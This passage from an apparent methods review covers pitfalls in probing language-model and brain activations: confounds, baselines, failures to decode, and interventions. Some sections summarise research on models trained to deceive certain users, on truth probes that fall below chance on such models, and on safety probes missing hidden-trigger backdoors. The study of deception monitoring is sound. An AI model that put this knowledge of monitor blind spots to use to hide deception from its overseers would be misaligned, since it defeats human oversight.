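The next test used harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which the probes had not been trained on. Depending on the model and the training data, the probes classified between 0% and 43% of them as harmful. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, but 5.4% of the harmless ones in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions.

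To find out what the probes were detecting, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless versions. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and a set of harmless instructions.

| Model | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites, same phrasing | Harmless rewrites, paraphrased |
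|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified roughly three-quarters of the harmless rewrites as malicious, so phrasing clearly mattered. Individual words also mattered, since the false-positive rate was between 40% and 80% on harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

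This evidence has two weaknesses. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, and a model might reasonably treat such a phrase as a misspelt harmful request. The recovery after paraphrasing is also ambiguous, because these probes tended to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless, including harmful ones. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would show whether the probes can still detect harm in new wording.

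When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The models could therefore make the distinction that the probes had missed. But a model may compute something when answering a question that it doesn't compute when only reading the prompt, so their accuracy doesn't show that the probed activations contained the answer.

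### What a word-count baseline can prove

Wang and colleagues also trained a much simpler classifier that didn't use a language model. It counted n-grams (single words or short runs of words) and combined the counts using naive Bayes, a basic statistical rule. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

A decoder that uses only word counts can score nearly as high as the probe on these datasets, so the probe's 99% is weak evidence that the network represents harm. This doesn't prove that the probe uses word counts, since two decoders can give the same answers using different information. Testing whether it does requires prompts on which word counts and harm would lead to different answers, such as the harmless rewrites.

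An n-gram baseline that does well can weaken a claim about a probe, but one that does badly doesn't rule out confounds, because n-grams don't capture all of them well. For example, a model may represent two texts as being about the same topic even when they share few words, and the probe may be reading the topic.

### Forty classes in forty blocks

A long dispute in neuroscience concerns an experiment confounded by time. Spampinato and colleagues recorded EEG from six people as they looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 object classes. Each photograph appeared for half a second, and all 50 from one class appeared in a row. A recurrent network identified the class in 82.9% of held-out trials, compared with a chance level of 2.5%.

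EEG signals drift slowly, partly because of electrical changes in the skin, so trials from the same block resemble each other, as neighbouring scans did in Schreiber and Krekelberg's simulations. Each class had its own 25-second block, and every test trial came from a block that had also supplied training trials. A decoder could therefore classify a test trial correctly just by detecting which block it came from.

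Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reanalysed the data and recorded a new participant, once with the original block design and once with the classes in random order.

| Data and labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original recordings, released code | 93.7% |
| Original recordings, slow signals filtered out | 29.7% to 32.4% |
| Original recordings, tested on a person left out of training | about 3% |
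| New recordings, classes in random order | 0.7% to 3.4% |
| New recordings in random order, one arbitrary label for each block | nearly 100% with the best classifiers |

The clearest evidence comes from the arbitrary labels. Each block of the random-order recordings contained photographs of many classes, but Li and colleagues gave every trial in a block the same label. Classifiers recovered these labels almost perfectly, so they must have been detecting the block. In the original recordings, a single millisecond of signal from a random moment in each trial gave 92.9% accuracy, which would be surprising if the decoder needed the brain's unfolding response to a picture. The result for a left-out person is less decisive, because brain signals differ between people and a decoder might not transfer even if it read a real response.

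The original group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that drift had inflated the original result, because they had inadvertently used unfiltered data. When they kept only fast signals, between 55 and 95 cycles per second, the original network's accuracy was 21.8% and a newer network's was 48.8%, both still far above the 2.5% expected by chance.

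Palazzo and colleagues supported these figures with recordings from the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. They argued that if the decoder relied on when a recording was made, it should assign these recordings to the class shown just before or just after. It did so in 3.8% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the network and the frequencies used, compared with 5% expected by chance. They also recorded people who saw the classes in random order. Decoders trained on arbitrary block labels reached at most 19.6%, much less than Li and colleagues had found. Palazzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Li and colleagues' sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes without reported breaks and may have left participants inattentive.

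Filtering removes slow drift, but each class in the original recordings still has its own block. The remaining 48.8% could come from anything else that changed between blocks, such as the person's posture or alertness. The blank-screen test rules this out only if the relevant signal continues when the pictures stop. In *Confounds in the Data*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues also argue that the newer network and analysis don't fix the confound. Showing the classes in random order separates class from time, and with correct labels both groups' decoders then performed at about chance. Palazzo and colleagues think rapid switching between classes suppresses the brain responses they hoped to decode. Even if they are right, the block recordings can't show how much of the 48.8% comes from those responses.

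A decoder's mistakes can sometimes reveal that it is reading drift in the recording. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a decoder trained to identify which letter a person was writing. It often confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not just letters with similar shapes. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, neighbouring letters were also close in time, so drift could explain these errors. Researchers can also isolate drift by recording from something that can't respond to pictures, as in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024), which used EEG recordings from ten watermelons.

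### Matching and crossing

Matching gives a confound the same distribution in both classes. To match prompt lengths, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of chat requests from each. Matching discards data and changes the population, since the selected chat requests are longer than typical ones. It also works only for properties the researcher thought to match, so matching lengths did not remove the difference in format.

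A crossed design includes every combination of the hidden variable and the confound, so that neither predicts the other. Some combinations may be rare or nonexistent, and creating them artificially can introduce new confounds, such as DeepSeek's style if it generates the missing cases. The number of combinations also doubles with each two-valued property, so five such properties require 32 sets of cases.

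Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a confound by reversing the confound's usual relation to the label in the training data. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this for probes that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 language models. Probability is the obvious confound, because models usually assign higher probability to grammatical sentences. Li and Kim trained some probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their collection and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to associate low probability with grammaticality. Yet average accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model.

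The same study also included a control that is possible when the hidden variable appears at a known point. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes", so probes on the token just before it should fail unless the sentences differ in some other way. Accuracy on that token stayed within 2.62 points of the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels, while probes in all 25 models detected errors from the incorrect word onwards.

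In this study's five strongest models, the probes that passed the test for success averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English sentences. But because that accuracy holds up under these controls, it is stronger evidence for a claim about grammar than 98.8% on benchmark questions is for a claim about evaluation awareness.

### Subtracting a surface baseline

A researcher can also train a baseline on surface features and attribute only the probe's advantage over it to the network. Conditional probing does this more carefully by measuring what the activations add to the surface features. Simply subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can be badly misleading, as Braun (2026) found in *Excess Separability* when trying to detect benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data.

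Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a set of suspect questions by training a probe to separate them from reference questions that the model can't have seen. The probe may succeed because the model memorised the suspect questions, but it may also succeed because the two sets differ in topic or style, particularly if researchers chose the reference questions for being newer than the model. Braun therefore requires reference questions that a reader couldn't distinguish from the suspect ones by their text. The best way to get them is to divide one pool of questions at random and withhold half of it from training, but only someone who controls the training can do this.

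Braun then simulated activations with no contamination and subtracted a surface baseline's accuracy from the probe's. As the number of surface features rose from 96 to 1,200, the false alarm rate rose from 3% to 99%. The larger baseline was harder to fit to the same number of questions, so its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, which widened the probe's lead even though the probe hadn't changed.

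Comparing layers with each other avoids this problem. If Aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer *l*, B is the baseline's accuracy, and the weights wₗ sum to zero, then

Σ wₗ(Aₗ − B) = Σ wₗAₗ

so the baseline cancels out. But surface differences may themselves be easier to decode at some layers than at others. Braun estimates this effect with a placebo, by splitting the reference questions into two groups and training probes to tell them apart. The model has seen neither group, so any pattern across the layers must come from something other than memorisation. Subtracting that pattern brought the false alarms in the simulations back to near the intended 5%.

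On real models, however, the correction depended heavily on how Braun split the reference questions. Its standard deviation across random splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled-label scores. So although the correction removes bias, it can add enough noise that a result is no longer statistically significant. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when Braun treated the correction as exact, and 0.0745 after accounting for its uncertainty.

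### Regressing out the confound

Researchers who have measured a confound can remove the part of the signals, or of the probe, that it predicts. *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* compares two ways of doing this for reaction time in brain decoding. Reaction time made a negligible difference in its data, although an earlier study had found a larger effect. Researchers therefore can't tell how much a decoder depends on a possible confound just from knowing that the confound is present.

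Li and Kim applied the method to their grammar probes, which consist of a single direction θ, the average activations for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. These probes also succeeded on 11.2% of tests that involved other properties, such as whether an event was plausible or a statement true. For comparison, grammar probes succeeded on 55.9% of the tests of grammar. Li and Kim calculated a direction φ for the other properties in the same way and subtracted the part of θ that lay along it:

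θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ

The adjusted probes performed almost as well as before. To check the method, Li and Kim subtracted an average of other grammar directions instead, and the probes could no longer detect grammaticality.

This adjustment removes only what φ captures, so it doesn't affect confounds that nobody measured. It can also remove too much if the hidden variable and the confound have similar directions. For example, if the cosine of the angle between θ and φ is 0.9, θ′ is only 44% as long as θ, so errors in estimating the averages matter more. If the variable and the confound coincide throughout the training data, the data can't be used to separate them.

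### Testing on a new source

Researchers can check for confounds they haven't noticed, and so can't match or subtract, by testing the probe on data that someone else collected in a different way. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections, graded on the European scale from A1 for beginners to C2.

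The collections differ in their mix of levels. In the Italian one, 96% of the essays are at A2 or B1, while in one of the English ones, 76% are at B2 or above. A probe could therefore predict the level fairly well by recognising the collection. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan compared results on a random fifth of the essays with results on a whole collection left out of training. They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

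| Decoder | Random fifth of essays | Unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes' lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so much of what they seemed to add to three simple measurements was specific to the collections they were trained on.

A lower score on a new source can have other causes. Most of the unseen collections were in a language missing from the training data, and different graders may have applied the scale differently. Even a decoder that measured proficiency perfectly would score lower if graders marked a text B1 in one collection and a similar text B2 in another. Inconsistent grading would also lower the baseline's score, but the baseline lost only 0.110, while the probes lost 0.208.

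Researchers who write all their data themselves can treat each kind of text as a separate source. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Kong and colleagues wrote eight types of scenario and trained probes to predict, for example, whether a character had acted intentionally. They tested the probes on each type after training them on the other seven, so that the probes could rely less on similarities between training and test stories.

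Testing a decoder on data from a new source helps only if the confound is no longer related to the hidden variable in that data. After the criticism of the EEG experiment, other researchers recorded two sessions with the same person, trained a decoder on one and tested it on the other. But both sessions used a block design, and *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) points out that class was still related to the time since the start of the session. A decoder could have learned this relation from the first session and used it in the second.

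## What a failure to decode shows

A network may carry a variable even when a decoder for it performs at chance. The decoder's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in a layer, and a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of information. The opposite error is also possible, because a decoder can appear to decode the hidden variable when it is only using a confound.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states this asymmetry formally. If a probe gives different outputs for two cases, the network's activations for those cases must differ. If the outputs are the same, the activations may be identical or may differ in a way the probe ignores. A probe can show that there is no difference only if it preserves all the information in the activations, and a classifier that reduces thousands of activations to a few probabilities discards much of it.

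Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a language model's activations almost surely identify the prompt, so information about the prompt can rarely be completely absent from them. A failed probe on such a model can at most show that a property of the prompt is hard to decode.

### Why a decoder can miss a variable

The simplest reason a decoder can score at chance when the information is present is a small test set. A score of 50% on 100 balanced cases is compatible with a true accuracy from about 40% to 60%. Even with a larger test set, a decoder can fail because it can't express the relation between the activations and the label, because it has too few training examples to learn that relation, or because the experimenter chose the wrong layer, position or label.

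A layer with two units is enough to show how a decoder can be unable to express a relation. Suppose each unit, h₁ and h₂, is either +1 or −1, and the hidden variable is 1 when their signs match and 0 when they differ. This is the XOR pattern again, now in the activations. The four possible patterns are the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a label. A linear probe predicts 1 when w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b is positive, so to get every corner right it needs

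w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two inequalities on the first line gives b > 0, and adding the two on the second gives b < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four, however much training data there is. The best straight boundary classifies three of the four corners correctly, but when the four patterns are equally common, ordinary fitting doesn't find it and the probe performs at chance, as with the two coins. A decoder with two hidden units can classify every pattern correctly by computing |h₁ + h₂|, which is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ.

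A decoder may also be able to represent a relation but not learn it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose hidden behaviour depends on a trigger that works like a pseudorandom function. No feasible algorithm can distinguish such a function's outputs from coin flips. A large enough decoder could represent the function and memorise the training cases, but learning to predict new cases better than chance from a feasible number of examples would violate a standard assumption of cryptography. This is a worst case, and the paper acknowledges that nonlinear probes may succeed with simpler triggers.

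### The Othello network

The best-known case of a misleading failure involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on 64 squares. Each move flips the opposing discs that lie in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only the sequence of squares played. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

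They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong 20.4% to 23.1% of the time, depending on the layer, only modestly better than the 26.7% to 28.9% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer. On the untrained network, these nonlinear probes were wrong at least 25.4% of the time, so they weren't working out the board themselves from whatever information a random network preserves. The standard deviations over 100 random seeds were at most 0.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

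In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it was the current player's colour and "yours" if it was the opponent's. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
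| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |
| Linear, untrained network | Black, white, empty | 26.7% | – |
| Nonlinear, untrained network | Black, white, empty | 25.4% | – |

(Nanda and colleagues also list accuracies of 34% to 37% for linear probes on an untrained network. Always guessing "empty" would do better than that, so the control by Li and colleagues is a safer guide.)

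With the new labels, a linear probe read the board better than the nonlinear probes had with the old ones. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so it makes sense for it to represent whether a disc belongs to the current player. "Mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so a disc's colour is the XOR of ownership and turn. Even if a linear probe can read both from the activations, it can't combine them to get the colour. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

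Linear probes for black and white still beat guessing by a wide margin. Garg (2026) explains why in *How High Is 0.6?* by training decoders on simple summaries of the moves, without using the network. One summary recorded who had placed each disc and how long ago, but ignored flips. A decoder trained on it predicted 80% of squares correctly, while the linear black-or-white probe got 74%, so that probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, compared with 81% from the move summary. Adding the activations to the summary improved a linear decoder's accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "yours" but did not improve it for black and white.

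Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" also work on models trained on several variants of the game, according to *MetaOthello* (2026). But a linear probe's success doesn't settle how the network organises the board. An ordinary linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead gave each square a vector r and each label a vector f. Their probe turns the activations into a matrix B with a learned linear map, then scores each combination of square and label as

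score = rᵀBf

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with just over half as many weights as the ordinary probe, and the ordinary probe's directions could be recovered from it. This shows that the 192 directions share a structure that separate probes don't reveal. It is consistent with the linear result, because each score is still a weighted sum of the activations.

Nanda and colleagues found that their probes of this network became less accurate towards the end of the game, although the network still predicted legal moves. This drop in accuracy remains unexplained. The network may not finish computing the board when there are easier ways to find a legal move, or the crowded board may be too hard for it to compute. The probes' errors don't distinguish between these explanations.

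### When a score falls below chance

A score slightly below chance is usually random variation. A score far below chance means the decoder consistently ranks cases in the wrong order, which it can do only if its input carries information related to the variable. If a decoder for a yes-or-no variable has an AUROC of 0.1, reversing its ranking gives 0.9.

Below-chance accuracy often occurs when a clue has one relation to the label in the training data and the opposite relation in the test data. Garg examines a published truth probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another. In Llama-2-13B, the probe was right on only 7% of statements that one number is smaller than another. A decoder given only the words scored 0%. A decoder would get all of these statements wrong if it had learned to answer "true" whenever the first number is larger.

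*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such a score can arise while the truth is still easy to decode. In research on deception, the score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the experiment, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

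Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. He then trained linear probes to read the secret bit from the final layer, just before the model answered. Probes fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials across three training runs of the model. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same held-out trials in every run.

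On an ally trial, the true bit is also the answer that the game prescribes. Jayabahu uses the term "perfect aliasing" for this complete agreement between two labels in the training data. Fitting a probe to the ally trials with either label uses the same numbers and produces the same probe. The training data therefore doesn't determine whether it is a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the true bit is 0. If ties count as half, then

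AUROC for the true bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The scores swap places in the second line because the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. Either one score is higher or the two tie, so the three probabilities sum to one, and so do the two AUROCs. A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

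The identity doesn't determine whether a probe fitted on ally trials will read the truth or its opposite on rival trials. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. Even in Gemma, the ally-fitted probe reached 1.000 at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones.

The true bit is the prescribed answer, reversed when the user is a rival. This makes it the XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, which no linear probe can compute from those two alone. Since the mixed probe does decode the true bit, the activations must contain something else from which a linear probe can read it.

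### What the aliasing experiment leaves open

The mixed probes were trained on 700 trials and the ally-fitted ones on about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal amounts of data. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels and how much from the extra data. More ally trials alone could not have resolved the ambiguity, though, because the two labels never differ in those trials.

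A more important limit is that the prompt contains the secret bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the prompt's text that the network carried forward. Decoding that copy wouldn't show that the model maintains a belief about what is true. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and includes a rule that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed version of Gemma, mixed probes were at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. An experimenter who had stopped at layer 16 would have missed the bit.

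None of the models in this harder version deceived rivals reliably. Probes fitted on ally trials still fell below chance for two models, to 0.374 and 0.285 at layer 40, but those models lied on only 55% and 64% of rival trials. Probes have therefore scored near zero on a reliably deceptive model only when the prompt states the bit.

Fitting on both kinds of trial also requires examples of deception with known true answers, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have. Without such examples, they can't use a below-chance score to tell whether a supposed truth probe has tracked the prescribed answer.

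### Frozen and refitted decoders

Researchers who compare decoding scores across prompts or stages of training can fit a new decoder for each condition to test whether the variable is readable there. They can instead fit one decoder and keep it frozen to test whether the variable is still readable in the same way.

Jayabahu compared the two using 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, all given to Llama-3.1-8B with the same weights. He fitted a linear probe on the ally trials of one version and applied it unchanged to the other 14. He also fitted a new probe on the ally trials of each version. The frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials, which suggests that the prompts did not reverse the model's representation of the truth. The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, so their scores alone could have suggested a reversal for some prompts.

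For the prompt with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. The frozen probe's score shows that a linear probe could read the truth from that prompt's activations, so the refitted probe's low score came from the direction that refitting had found.

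A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe fitted on the stated bit to the inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, although probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. The information was available, but in a form that the old probe couldn't decode. Reporting both the frozen and refitted scores lets readers recognise either case. If both probes fail, the information may be gone, or both may have missed it.

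Researchers can't freeze a direction when they compare models of different sizes, because a direction in one model's activations has no counterpart in another's. The choice of fitting prompts can then matter a lot, as Noël (2026) shows in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. The paper studied directions that separate prompts announcing an evaluation from prompts that resemble ordinary use. Directions built from different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the wording was the same, where 1 means identical directions, but the similarity between directions built from different wordings was only 0.37. Across four models from one family, the correlation between model size and score was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Researchers therefore can't tell from a single wording whether a low score in the smaller models reflects the models or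 the prompt.

The score can also fall because the new inputs contain less information. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies, which required them to infer how much the true effect varied between studies. When the studies became noisier, the share of variance that probes could explain in one key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Garg had generated the data and could therefore calculate the best score attainable from the full input, which fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probes achieved 78% of the possible improvement over a simple baseline before the change and 82% after it, so the networks' representations had not become less informative relative to their inputs.

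### Making a negative result informative

A failure to decode means more if the same analysis would have found the variable had it been there. Experimenters can test this by planting a signal. They choose a direction v of length one in the activations, code the hidden variable z as +1 or −1, and replace each activation vector h with

h′ = h + αzv

They then rerun the entire analysis with increasing values of α until the decoder finds the signal reliably. Suppose the activations along v are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the other directions don't help predict their variation. With α = 0.25, the decoder can then reach an accuracy of at most about 60%. A test with 100 balanced cases would often miss a signal of that size, so a null result would be only weak evidence against one.

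*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) uses planted signals in this way to interpret a negative result about networks during training. Its test became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal in the real measurements, and the paper makes no claim about weaker signals. The genomics method *SeqMaestro* (2026) includes a similar check. It simulates labels from five real features and tests whether the analysis recovers them. The *SeqMaestro* paper argues that an empty result is worth reporting if the analysis would have found a planted effect of comparable size.

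The planted signal should also test whether the method can produce the result that the real measurement didn't. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how steeply a loss rises and found a value of about 2 everywhere. Before that reading, the measure had returned 4.00 on a planted case designed to give 4, which showed that it wasn't stuck at 2.

A signal planted along one direction tests only whether the analysis can find a linear code. To test a nonlinear decoder, experimenters can randomly set r to +1 or −1 for each case and add α(rv₁ + rzv₂), where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular directions. Neither direction reveals z on its own, but the two added components have the same sign when z is +1 and opposite signs when it is −1. A linear probe should miss this signal, while a nonlinear decoder with enough data should find it if α is large enough.

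Learning curves, which plot held-out accuracy after training on, for instance, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training cases, help show whether the decoder had enough data. If accuracy is still rising at the end, it is too early to report a failure. Garg's nonlinear black-or-white probe, for example, reached only 89% with about 4,700 positions per square, while Li and colleagues got 98% with more data. A flat curve at chance is better evidence of failure, but it isn't conclusive, because a decoder can stay near chance on an XOR-like code until it has enough examples and then improve sharply. Plotting the curve for a planted nonlinear signal beside the real one shows roughly where such an improvement would begin.

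One can test whether the failure depends on the form of the code by trying several classes of decoder. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) did this for 72 combinations of six language models and twelve tasks. Applying the model's own output layer to intermediate activations was enough to decode the information in 61 combinations. Rescaling the activations before applying the output layer worked for one more, and a decoder with a hidden layer worked for another five. Every decoder failed on the remaining five. If the study had used only the model's own output layer, it would have counted eleven failures, six of them wrongly.

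Stronger decoders can more easily memorise the training cases, so each one needs its own control task. In six cases involving the colours of objects, the decoder with a hidden layer scored well on both the real task and the control task. The paper counts these as failures to decode, because the decoder could have succeeded on the real task by memorising the training cases.

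## Whether the network uses what can be decoded

A probe can accurately decode information that the network doesn't use. The toy network, for example, keeps all three cues, but its output depends only on the third. A probe could recover *z* equally well from a network that keeps the same cues but whose output depends on the majority. To find out which information a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and measure the effect on its output.

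### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, set out an argument that neuroscientists often leave implicit. They call its conclusion the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of it. The argument has four premises:

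1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from the activity, the activity contains information about the conditions.
2. If a group of neurons represents something, there must be a way to decode it, because the rest of the brain has to.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear decoder resembles a neuron adding up weighted inputs, so the brain could read whatever a linear decoder can.

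Few people dispute that decodable activity contains information, but Ritchie and colleagues reject the inference that the brain can use whatever a linear decoder can extract. Neuroscientists already reject this inference for nonlinear decoders, which can extract information the brain could not. Linear decoders are "informationally greedy" too, because they use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes anything like it.

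Researchers can decode the orientation of stripes from brain scans of the primary visual cortex, which does represent orientation, but they don't know what the decoder relies on. The columns of cells that prefer one orientation are too small for an ordinary scan to resolve. The decoder might use uneven sampling of the columns, large-scale biases in the cortex's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Decoding accuracy would therefore be a poor guide to which area represents motion.

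The argument works better for artificial networks, because an experimenter can record every activation exactly and the next layer usually begins by computing weighted sums of them. A linearly decodable variable is therefore available to the next layer, but that layer may not use it, just as the network that acts on the third cue does not use the first two.

Decoding can still count as partial evidence of use. If a network uses a variable, some decoder must be able to recover it, so we would expect a high score. The strength of the evidence depends on how often probes also succeed on variables the network doesn't use. Suppose they succeed on 95% of used variables. If they also succeed on 90% of unused ones, a success multiplies the odds of use by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, compared with 9.5 if they succeed on 10%.

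Ritchie and colleagues accept decoding as one line of evidence among several and give it more weight when the decoded activity predicts behaviour. Williams and colleagues could decode an object's shape category from the lateral occipital cortex, a visual area, only on trials where the person answered correctly. In earlier visual areas, they could decode it on incorrect trials too. This suggests that people relied on the lateral occipital cortex, but a region's activity can also predict behaviour because it correlates with information the brain uses elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues therefore want a psychological model to link the activity to behaviour. One such model predicts that people respond faster when the activity is further from the decoder's boundary, and experiments have confirmed this.

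### Decoding what the task doesn't require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used language inference to test how often probes succeed on a variable that the network had no reason to use. They selected 69,652 training pairs from MultiNLI in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network tell the answers apart. They built a similar training set in which every sentence had a singular subject, and another in which every sentence had a singular object.

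For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of MultiNLI, in which these properties varied. They then froze the networks and trained probes with one hidden layer of 200 units to predict each property from the sentence vectors. The probes' data included both values of each property, and different words marked the property in the training and test sentences. The table gives probe accuracy (chance is 50%) for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations.

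| Initial word vectors | Property in training | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Varied | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pretrained | Constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random | Varied | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random | Constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant in training made almost no difference to how accurately probes could decode it. The other three network designs gave similar results, with gaps of less than three points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell when the vectors started out random. Even then, the probes beat chance for properties that had never varied in training.

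The networks trained on constant properties also did about as well as the others on matching test pairs, and usually slightly better, which confirms that they didn't need the property for those pairs. The experiment shows that the probes' scores would have been about the same whether or not tense could help with the task, but it doesn't show that the networks trained on varied sentences ignored tense.

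Ravichander and colleagues also ran a synthetic version, in which they knew exactly what the task required. The network read two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. In one condition, they inserted a *c* after the first letter of a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it from the network's activations considerably more often than chance. When they reduced the network from 600 units to 10, task accuracy stayed about the same but the probe's accuracy fell. A network with spare capacity may therefore retain details of its input that it doesn't need, as untrained networks also do.

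### Removing the probe's direction

The simplest intervention removes the direction that a linear probe has found:

1. Fit a probe for the variable and scale its weight vector to length one, giving ŵ.
2. Subtract from each activation vector *h* the part that lies along this direction: h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.
3. Let the later layers compute the output from h′.
4. Measure how much performance drops.
5. Repeat with random directions, since any change to the activations can do harm.

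The original probe now fails, because ŵ·h′ is zero for every input. Researchers have often taken a large drop in the network's performance as evidence that it used the variable, and no drop as evidence that it didn't.

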